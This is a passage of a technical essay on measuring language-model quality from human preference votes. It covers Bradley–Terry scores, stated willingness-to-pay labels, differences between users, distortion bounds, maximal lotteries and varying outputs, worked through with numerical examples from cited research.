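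The theorem also covers only votes on answers to one prompt at a time. A judge could instead choose between gambles, such as correcting a spelling mistake for certain or having a small chance of correcting a medical error. If the judge is indifferent when that chance is 0.2%, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of improvements if the judge consistently maximises expected value.

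### Why Bradley–Terry scores don't restore the sizes

The gap between two answers' Bradley–Terry scores reflects only how often people choose one over the other, though developers who train models on votes often treat it as a difference in value. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. If both corrections win 99% of the time, the gap in each case is ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6.

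The model could even rank the two corrections in the wrong order. Voters often miss factual errors, so the medical correction might win only 60% of the time and get a gap of 0.4. The spelling correction would then look more than ten times as valuable.

Win rates do give some information about the size of an improvement. People choose more consistently as the difference between two options grows, which *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes as one of the most robust findings in psychology. If one answer wins 60% of the time and another wins 75%, the second probably has the larger advantage. But win rates become much less informative once nearly everyone agrees, because even a difference ten times larger can hardly raise them further.

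Even for close comparisons, inferring the size of an improvement from how often it wins requires an assumption about the randomness in people's choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that an evaluator with unlimited data can recover relative sizes from votes if the randomness follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If judges never made mistakes, the evaluator could recover only the order. The information about size comes entirely from the pattern of mistakes, so an incorrect model of the mistakes gives incorrect sizes.

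Votes alone can't show whether the assumption is right. Suppose a judge's impression favours answer X by 1 point on 80% of occasions and answer Y by 6 points on the other 20%. The judge picks X 80% of the time, although the average impression favours Y by 0.4 points. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that without some assumption about the randomness, we can't tell from choice frequencies even which option a person values more on average.

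Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets contain only one vote on each pair of answers, which is too little to estimate how often either would win. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. But it still learns only how often people agree on which answer is better, so if everyone prefers two corrections to the original answers, it can't tell which correction is the larger improvement.

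### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for the missing information directly. A labeller picks the better of two answers, then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount the labeller's willingness to pay.

The researchers built a dataset called CardinalPrefs by hiring five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelance labellers, to judge more than 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than voting alone. On a small set of pairs that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

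For some items, the amounts are relative values instead of sums of money. The researchers gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and asked labellers to value others relative to it. The labellers were also judging answers to other people's questions, so they had to imagine what a better answer would be worth.

Some of the data look unreliable. One example of a high value, 6.34, compares a full answer about data structures with the text "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message that probably replaced the model's real answer when someone processed the data.

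Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model because their distribution is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes a logistic curve only for the random error in each comparison and allows the true differences between answers to have any distribution.

Their most direct test resembles the example with three prompts. Two models differed on only three answers, so a labeller could compare them all and say which model was better overall. The labeller also voted on each answer and stated an amount. The researchers checked whether training on the votes or on the amounts would select the labeller's preferred model. In this simple case, training on votes favours the model that wins more prompts, and training on amounts favours the one with the larger total.

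| Method | Picked the preferred model (401 cases) | When the methods disagreed (48 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Amounts | 90.3% | 91.7% |

The 7-point difference is about five times its standard error. The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeller had no preference, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, choosing by amounts matched the labeller's preference 32 times and choosing by votes matched it 4 times.

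The votes were therefore usually enough, but using the amounts corrected many of the errors made by relying on votes alone. The experiment may overstate this benefit, because labellers who have just stated three amounts may add them up when they choose between the models. The researchers also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded one that had given promising results, which makes a favourable result more likely.

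### Training a chatbot on the amounts

The usual way to train on votes is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. Whitfill and Slocum changed the goal of this training so that the gap between two answers' scores should match the stated amount. For each pair, training tries to reduce

> (score of better answer − score of worse answer − amount)²

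A pair with an amount of 5 therefore calls for a gap five times as large as a pair with an amount of 1.

Researchers compared training a model on how much better one answer is than another (amounts) with training it only on which answer is better (votes). They first used a reward model in place of a human judge, so they knew the exact value of every answer. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and measured its improvement using the same kind of values. Training on amounts improved the model about 50% more than training on votes. It also produced a better model after 2,000 steps than training on votes did after more than 14,000. This shows what accurate amounts could add, but the amounts people give are much noisier.

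The benefit was smaller and less consistent with the human judgments in CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model scored the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged how important each difference was and whether it was about substance or style.

| Test | Trained on votes | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
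| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on how much people preferred one response to another made almost no difference when every pair counted equally, but it helped on pairs with higher stakes. Training on votes, which record only which response people preferred, did better on style. Whitfill and Slocum see this as evidence that votes steer a model toward less important improvements.

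The pattern fits the paper's theory, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports significance tests only for the experiment with three prompts. The style result could come from very few pairs, since 66.7% and 55.6% match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9. On differences in substance, both models did worse than guessing.

The results also depend heavily on a setting that limits how far training can change the model. With the loosest limit tested, training on amounts scored 65.0% on all pairs and training on votes scored 50.0%. With the strictest, both scored 34.0%. When pairs were weighted by amount, training on amounts did better at every setting, but its advantage ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points.

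The Arena-Hard result is itself a win rate, so it can't show that the new model delivers more value. On knowledge and reasoning tests with known answers, the two models scored within half a percentage point of each other.

### Would people really pay?

The labellers in the study could name a large amount without having to pay it. Economists can discourage inflated answers with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. A person states a maximum price, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the person buys the item at the drawn price.

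This gives people a reason to state their true value. Suppose an answer is worth $6 to someone. If they say $8 and the drawn price is $7, they have to pay $7 for something worth $6 to them. If they say $4 and the drawn price is $5, they miss a purchase that would have left them $1 better off.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that real payments are difficult to arrange for chatbot answers and that hypothetical amounts are usually not very different. They cite a paper by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, which compared hypothetical and real payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, which offers some support for the second claim. But the mean was 2.60, because people in a few studies overstated what they would pay by a factor of ten or more.

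Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate larger amounts by a larger factor. This can change which model has the larger total, whereas overstating every amount by the same factor would not. The paper's basic equation predicts a real payment of $3.89 when people say they would pay $7.18, and $10.24 when they say $26.55. Its examples of the ratio between stated and real payments at other amounts don't match this equation, but they also show the exaggeration growing.

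Using predicted real payments instead of stated amounts can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose model A wins one prompt by a stated $26.55 and model B wins three by a stated $7.18 each. A leads by $26.55 to $21.54 in stated amounts, but B leads by $11.67 to $10.24 in predicted real payments.

More recent evidence on ordinary purchases is somewhat reassuring. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) analysed 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. Asking people directly, as Whitfill and Slocum did, was more accurate than inferring amounts from choices between products with different prices. People again exaggerated more for more valuable products, perhaps because they ignore their budgets when they don't have to pay. The exaggeration may matter little for everyday chatbot answers, where most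 improvements are worth small sums, but it could distort the amounts people give in the rare high-stakes cases that this method is meant to capture.

Hypothetical bids for chatbots can still contain useful information. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four unnamed models. They ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. On average, all three measures put the models in the same order. A person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time, the best agreement between any two measures in the study.

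In that study, the bids would not have changed an evaluator's choice of model. But people bid for a subscription to a whole model, so the study doesn't test whether bid amounts can separate important prompts from trivial ones.

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) found a weaker connection between ratings and money. 117 people rated text from four models and bid up to $15 for access to the one they preferred. Participants knew how the bidding procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, worked, but nobody paid. People who gave their preferred model's style higher ratings did not bid significantly more. They may not have thought good style was worth paying for, or their bids may have been too noisy for such a small study to detect a difference.

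### Is $5 worth five times as much as $1?

An evaluator who adds up dollar amounts from different prompts has to assume that each extra dollar is worth the same. This is reasonable for one person and small sums. It fails for large sums, because someone with $200 to spend can't offer $5,000 to avoid a dangerous medical mistake, however much they want to.

People may also not think of their answers as prices. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that when surveys ask how much people would pay to address a public issue, the amounts mostly express how strongly people feel about it. The amounts therefore often vary too little with the size of the benefit. A labeller who thinks this way might offer $5 to avoid an error that wastes a day and $6 to avoid one that wastes a week. These amounts would rank the errors correctly but greatly understate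 the difference between them. The problem may be smaller here, because paying for a better chatbot answer is more like an ordinary purchase than like paying to address a public issue.

People also differ in the amounts they use to express the same judgment. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, but the sums they awarded varied much more. A dollar scale has no upper limit, so two people who want an equally severe punishment may award $100,000 and $10 million.

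Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This doesn't change which model is best for a single labeller, but with several labellers it can erase real differences in stakes, as standardising ratings can. If one labeller gets mostly medical questions and another mostly trivia, a $20 improvement for the first may count no more than a $2 improvement for the second.

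This is a particular risk in CardinalPrefs because each training item has an amount from only one labeller. If the researchers assigned items at random, the labellers probably received similar mixtures of prompts, since they judged about 5,000 items each on average. But if one labeller valued better answers more than another, rescaling would still hide that difference. If the amounts are left in dollars, a labeller may offer more only because they have more money.

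## What happens when users want different things?

Two people can disagree about an answer without either making a mistake. An experienced programmer may want three lines of code, while a beginner may want an explanation of each line. Researchers call real differences like this heterogeneity, to distinguish them from random error.

Some users also have more to gain than others, just as one judge can have more at stake on some prompts than on others. One user may depend on a model's answer while another barely notices which model wrote it. If an evaluator pools their votes, a large group with little to gain can outvote a small group with a lot to gain.

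### What pooled votes measure

Suppose every answer is worth between 0 and 1 to the user who receives it. Let L be the value of model A's answer minus the value of model B's, for one user and one task. If the user votes as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the probability of a vote for A is

> σ(βL) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βL))

Here σ is the logistic function, and β measures how reliably people vote for the answer they value more. If β were 0 they would vote at random, and if it were very large they would almost never make a mistake. With β = 5, the probabilities are:

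| Difference in value, L | Chance of a vote for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.1% |
| 0.4 | 88.1% |
| 0.6 | 95.3% |
| 0.8 | 98.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% |

The first 0.2 of value adds 23 percentage points to A's chance of a vote, and the last 0.2 adds only one.

An evaluator who collects one vote from each of many users learns the average of these probabilities. The difference in mean value is the average of L itself:

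> win rate = E[σ(βL)]
>
> difference in mean value = E[L]

If σ were a straight line, the evaluator could work out either quantity from the other. Because σ flattens, a user who gains 1.0 adds little more to the win rate than a user who gains 0.6. The flattening doesn't affect the ranking if everyone has the same L, but it can reverse the ranking if they don't.

Suppose β is 5 and the users fall into two groups:

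| Group | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of a vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 31.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 68.1% | 0 | 0.2 | 26.9% |

A's win rate is 0.319 × 99.3% + 0.681 × 26.9%, or 50%, so the models look equally good even though A's mean value is 0.319 and B's is 0.681 × 0.2, or 0.136. If the minority shrinks to 30% of users, A's win rate falls to 48.6%, although its mean value is still more than twice B's. B wins more often despite its lower mean value whenever the minority makes up between 16.7% and 31.9% of users.

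The problem is smaller when people vote less reliably. With β = 1, the first 0.2 of value adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a vote and the last 0.2 adds 4, so the curve is almost straight. The evaluator needs more votes to average out the noise, but the average is closer to the right quantity.

### How much value can a ranking lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion:

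> distortion = mean value of the best model / mean value of the model that the method picks

A method's overall distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations of users, given unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best model, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half the available value.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user votes only once and there are many models, no method can guarantee a distortion below

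> (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. The proof extends the example with two groups to many models. A minority values one special model at 1 and all the others at 0, while the majority values the special model at 0 and each of the others at some small amount. The group sizes are such that every model wins half of its comparisons against every other model. All the models therefore look the same in the votes, and the evaluator can only guess which one is special. With 20 models and the values from the example, a random guess has a mean value of 0.145, compared with 0.319 for the special model, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of models grows and the majority's gain shrinks.

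A Bradley–Terry ranking can lose more than this, because it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each model by the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn opponents. The fitted scores reproduce each model's total number of wins, so if all models face the same mix of opponents, and a model's comparison with itself counts as a tie, then

> share of comparisons A wins = average over opponents y of σ(sA − sy)

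The right-hand side rises with A's score, and the opponents' scores are the same whichever model we put in A's place. The model with the larger share of wins therefore has the higher score.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how the Borda count can favour a mediocre option. Suppose three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths as follows:

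| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries both have a mean value of 1.33, and medium ones have a mean of 1. But if people vote with β = 1, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either alternative, so they rank first. A real leaderboard would probably report such a small lead as a tie, but even a tie wouldn't show that medium summaries have a lower mean value.

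The Borda count also depends on which options people compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, the order of two answers reverses when a third answer's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, even though nobody's preferences change. This would happen even with unlimited votes.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery combines the votes differently, by giving each model a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are chosen so that no model beats a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, each model gets a probability of one third.

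The lottery's distortion exactly matches the lower limit for methods with one vote per user. The proof replaces the curve σ with straight lines, which gives

> win rate of x over y − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × mean value of x − ℓ × mean value of y)

where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β. Let x be the lottery and y the model with the highest mean value. Since y doesn't beat the lottery, the left-hand side is at least 0. The best model's mean value is therefore at most ¼ / ℓ times the lottery's, and ¼ / ℓ is the same expression as the lower limit. For the Borda count, the proof needs this step twice, so its guarantee is the square of the lottery's:

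| β | Chance of voting for the better answer when L is 1 | Maximal lotteries | Borda count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the Borda count may be lower than the values in the last column. Gölz and colleagues show only that it is higher than the worst case for maximal lotteries and that it grows at least about as fast as β.

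### When do Bradley–Terry scores fit a mixed population?

Evaluators might hope to detect the problem by checking how well the Bradley–Terry scores fit the votes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a perfect fit. There must be a positive number h for each answer such that

> odds that A beats B = h(A) / h(B)

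for every pair that people compare. It follows that the odds multiply along a chain, so the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C.

Mixing users usually breaks this rule. Suppose half the users have Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have no preference. Across all users, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Multiplying the odds predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. When no set of scores fits the votes perfectly, Pukdee and colleagues show that the usual method finds the closest approximation to the vote shares, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. The choice of pairs can therefore change the scores even with unlimited data.

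But whether the condition holds doesn't show how the models compare in mean value. In the mixture with scores of 4, 2 and 0, a single set of scores fits badly but still puts the models in the right order. In the lower-limit proof, every win rate is 50%, so equal scores fit perfectly even though one model is worth more than twice as much as the others.

A poor fit may also have little effect on a real ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that giving each model in Arena a single score produces the wrong odds for votes between related models, such as two versions of the same model. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, because most votes are between unrelated models.

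### Do real leaderboards lose this much?

Gölz and colleagues conclude from their results that the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena could have a mean value about β times lower than another model's. They also point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that for some ways of choosing pairs the loss has no upper limit.

The theorems describe what could happen, since they allow any population, including one in which a minority cares intensely, the majority hardly cares at all, and the two groups almost exactly cancel out. Nobody has shown that Arena's voters are like this. Checking would require knowing how much they value the answers, which can't be learned from their votes. The theorems do show that collecting more votes won't fix the problem.

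Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion with real preferences, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one vote per person and used separate ratings to measure the value of the result. A training method based on maximal lotteries, which treated everyone alike, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. A method that could choose differently for different groups reduced this to 1.08. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases. We can learn little about fifty language models from four coffees, but the experiment shows how an evaluator with both ratings and votes could measure the loss instead of assuming the worst case.

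Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of standard training on votes can grow exponentially with β if the trained model has to stay close to the original. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for training that caps the estimated rewards, and they describe the standard method in their subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

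### Asking the same user again

With one vote per user, a population of indifferent people can look the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Repeated votes can separate them. Suppose each user in the two-group example votes three times, independently, on the same pair of answers. About 32.6% of users would choose A every time and 26.6% would choose B every time, compared with 12.5% for each if everyone were indifferent. The higher figure for A also shows that A's supporters are more consistent, which under the Bradley–Terry model means they gain more. Two votes per user would reveal the split but not which side gains more, because A and B would each be chosen twice by 36.4% of users.

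Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeats an evaluator needs to rank models by mean value. The number depends on the smallest gap in mean value between any two models. One approach is to estimate L for each user and task, limit the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average the results. This requires a number of repeats proportional to 1 / gap², so halving the gap takes four times as many, because limiting the estimates biases them. If a user's true L is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so averaging over more users doesn't remove the error.

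Better methods need a number of repeats that grows only with log(1 / gap), so each halving of the gap adds roughly the same number of votes. One of them replaces the usual estimate, which is based on ln(wins / losses), with

> estimate of L = (1 / β) × (H(wins) − H(losses))

where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. If a user picks A three times out of three, the usual formula gives infinity, while this one gives 1.83 / β. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the logarithmic growth.

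They also describe a method that randomly decides how many repeats to request for each task and gives more weight to the rarer, longer series. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per user and task but occasionally needed many more from the same person.

The logarithm hides a strong dependence on β. For the randomised method, Aiyer and Shao's limit on the error from stopping after d repeats is

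> 2 × σ(β)^(d + 1) / (β × (d + 1) × (1 − σ(β)))

With β = 1, ten repeats bring this below 0.03. With β = 5, it takes nearly 300, because people with a strong preference almost always vote the same way, and telling 98% from 99% requires many votes. These counts are enough even in the worst case, so an evaluator may need fewer, but nobody will judge the same two answers 300 times.

Public voting sites collect very few repeat votes on the same comparison. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 data averaged fewer than three votes per user, and most of those votes were on different comparisons.

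The theory also assumes that each repeated vote is independent of the earlier ones. Someone who sees the same two answers again a minute later will probably remember their first vote and repeat it. Ten votes may then contain no more information than one, and the evaluator will mistake the repetition for a strong preference. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting a user's repeated votes be perfectly correlated. Waiting a few days between votes should help, but it slows the study and some people won't come back.

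Even independent repeats measure only the product βL, and Aiyer and Shao assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Suppose the minority in the two-group example gains only 0.2 from A but reads the answers so carefully that its β is 25. Since 25 × 0.2 = 5, these users still vote for A 99.3% of the time. A's mean value is now 0.064 and B's is still 0.136, so B is the better model, but the votes look the same as before, however many times people repeat them. An evaluator who treats consistency as strength of preference will give careful people's opinions too much weight.

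### How much do users' rankings differ?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

Much of this disagreement could be noise. The users had an average of 59 prompts each. Every comparison involves two models, so that is roughly six votes per model, and a win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose that every user had exactly the same preferences and that the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points. The expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones would then be only about

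> 10 / √(10² + 20²) = 0.45 to 15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.60

Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models with Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it slightly after each vote. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall one, close to what chance could produce among users with identical tastes. The Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 for Elo and 0.04 for Bradley–Terry comes from the calculation, not from people's tastes. Bradley–Terry scores are very unstable with so few votes. For example, a model that wins both of its comparisons has no finite maximum-likelihood score.

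The researchers tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but not whether they were lower than noise alone would make them. They did find some sign of real differences between people. A program that used a person's topics and writing style predicted that person's Elo ratings with 35% less error than assuming the average, although they tested it on only 18 people.

Larger groups give more reliable evidence. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), the paper behind Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard, found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of these differences are also noise, since closely matched models can swap places by chance, but noise alone wouldn't obviously explain why the gap is so much larger for age.

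Preferences also vary with the language of the prompt. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped Arena's votes by prompt language. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models 42–47% of the time. For instance, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash overall, but several non-English groups strongly preferred Gemini. Typical pairs must show less disagreement, since these five were selected for having the most.

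### One ranking or several?

If users differ this much, a leaderboard could publish several rankings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted 389 rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes. Most of the rankings were for a particular language, type of task or combination of the two. They looked for a small set of rankings that covers most votes, where a ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a minimum probability of winning, such as 65%. At one such threshold, five rankings covered 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21%.

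The comparison exaggerates the benefit because it counts a vote as covered if any one of the five rankings predicted the winner. If one ranking strongly favoured model A over model B and another strongly favoured B over A, the two would cover every vote between those models, even if people had voted at random. Some rankings were also based on as few as 50 votes on 52 models, and the researchers measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. A fairer test would use new votes and choose a ranking from the user's language and task before looking at each vote.

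Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. This doesn't show that people want different things either. If everyone agreed that one model was slightly better and voted for it 64% of the time, the 36% of votes against it would cancel an equal number in its favour, also making 72%. Their comparison with random groups of votes is better evidence, because rankings by language separated the models much more clearly than rankings from random groups did.

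A single ranking can also serve different users better if its top places include a model that each large group likes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In another, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. For any two models, the share of people who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts a, b and c on top in both. If people try the top three, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will see only the three models they like least.

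Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want every top-k list to be locally stable, meaning that at most 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the list fails. Replacing c with f would fix it. In simulations based on Arena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking's top five failed this test when users with the same kind of task had similar preferences, and its top four failed when those preferences were most alike. The rankings from the researchers' own method passed every time. That method needs several votes from each user and chooses comparisons based on the user's earlier votes, so Arena couldn't just apply it to the votes it already has.

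Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which sets each model's probability to make the lowest win rate in any group as high as possible. On Arena data, the ordinary maximal lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes the researchers had set aside, the robust lottery did better than the ordinary one for the groups with the lowest win rates and slightly worse for those with the highest.

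Both proposals still use only the direction of people's preferences, so they don't find the model with the highest mean value. But that may matter less to people who can choose their own model. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally large groups, each of which values one answer at 1 and the other at 0. Giving everyone the same answer produces a mean value of 0.5, while giving each group its preferred answer produces a mean of 1. A company that must buy one model for all its staff needs to know which has the highest mean value, but an individual mainly needs to know which models are popular with people with similar needs.

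### Averaging ratings across people

Ratings avoid the problem with pooled votes if people report value accurately. In the original two-group example, if users rated each answer from 0 to 1, A would average 0.319 and B 0.136. Each user would need to rate each answer only once, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know β.

But an average of ratings gives more weight to people who spread their scores more widely, as the model of the rater showed. Suppose A saves 32 users an hour each compared with B, and B saves 68 other users 12 minutes each compared with A. The 32 users are sparing with their scores and give A a 6 and B a 4. The other 68 give B a 5 and A a 4:

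| | Users who gain from A | Users who gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 32 | 68 |
| Minutes saved per user | 60 | 12 |
| Difference in rating per user | 2 | 1 |
| Total minutes saved | 1,920 | 816 |
| Total difference in rating | 64 | 68 |

B has the higher mean rating, although A saves more than twice as much time. Standardising each person's ratings would make this worse, because with only two ratings per person it preserves only which one is higher. B would then win by 68 to 32, as in a vote without mistakes.

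The evaluator has to choose a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, and can't determine from the votes which scale is right. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1, but they let the values of some people's best and worst answers differ by much less than 1. If an evaluator stretched each person's scale so that their worst answer was worth 0 and their best was worth 1, the majority's gain of 0.2 in the two-group example would become 1. B would then have the higher mean value, 0.681 to 0.319.

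Shirali and colleagues give a reason to use averages. Votes can't reveal whether the same amount has been added to the value one person places on every answer, so a method of combining people's values shouldn't depend on that amount. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's values meet this requirement. Multiplying people's values together fails because adding such an amount can change how the answers rank. The researchers then give every person the same weight because they think any other choice would need a strong justification. But equal weights treat people's gains equally only if one unit of value means the same for everyone. Minutes saved are easier to compare than points on a scale, though an hour may still matter more to a nurse between shifts than to someone with a free afternoon.

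## What happens when the value of a model's answers varies from run to run?

A language model usually gives a different answer when someone asks it the same thing again, because it picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Win rate and mean value can therefore rank two models differently, even with one user, one prompt and fixed preferences.

Suppose a user sends the same prompt to two models many times. Model A's answers are worth 4 in 60% of runs and nothing in the rest, while model B's are always worth 3. A wins 60% of the comparisons, but its mean value is only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 3 for B, because A wins by 1 and loses by 3.

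### Comparing distributions and comparing averages

A win rate compares every answer A might give with every answer B might give:

> A's win rate = average, over A's answers, of the share of B's answers that each one beats

The value of one of A's answers affects A's win rate only through the share of B's answers it beats, while A's mean doesn't depend on B's answers. If A's good answers were worth 40 instead of 4, its mean would rise from 2.4 to 24, but its win rate would stay at 60%. If they were worth 2.9, A would never win, although its mean would fall only to 1.74.

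The mean is the right measure when value adds up over many uses. Someone who sends 100 prompts like this one can expect a total value of about 300 from B and 240 from A.

The win rate is the right measure when only the order of the answers matters. Suppose two agencies each send one slogan to a client, who will buy the better one. If the rival agency uses model B, an agency that wants the contract should use model A, because the contract pays the same whatever the margin of the win.

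Neither measure fits a user who can recognise a bad answer and try again. Two runs of A produce at least one good answer 84% of the time, so a user who keeps the better answer gets an average value of 3.36, compared with 3 from B. This calculation ignores the time it takes to read a second answer.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes a more general case for win rates. It proves that a win rate against some chosen set of answers, or a transformed version of one, is the only kind of evaluation based solely on preferences that respects both those preferences and how often a model gives each answer. A reward model's average score is equivalent to a transformed win rate only if the Bradley–Terry formula holds. The proof is a good reason to report win rates when only votes are available. It doesn't make the win rate a better guide to total value, because in the example B is still worth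 more to someone who uses it every day.

### Three models that beat each other in a circle

Run-to-run variation can also produce results that no ranking fits. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three models, each of which is equally likely to produce any of three answers:

| Model | Values of its answers | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
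| Y | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

There are nine ways to pair an answer from X with one from Y. X's 9 beats all three of Y's answers, and its 2 and 4 each beat only Y's 1, so X wins five of the nine pairings. Y beats Z at the same rate, and so does Z against X.

A single score per model can't represent this cycle. Scoring X above Y and Y above Z also puts X above Z, even though Z beats X. A Bradley–Terry fit predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but one model in each pair actually wins 56% of the time.

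The user consistently prefers a 9 to an 8, an 8 to a 7 and so on, so a score for each answer would reproduce all of these choices. The cycle appears only when we try to reduce each model's mixture of answers to one number that predicts its wins.

The means are equal in this example, but they don't have to be. If X's best answer were worth 90 instead of 9, X's mean would be 32, and it would still lose to Z five times in nine. Munos and colleagues propose a training method that aims for a maximal lottery, which here would use each of the three models a third of the time. Changing the 9 to 90 wouldn't change any wins, so the mixture would stay the same. Its mean would be 14, less than half of X's.

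### Do real models form cycles?

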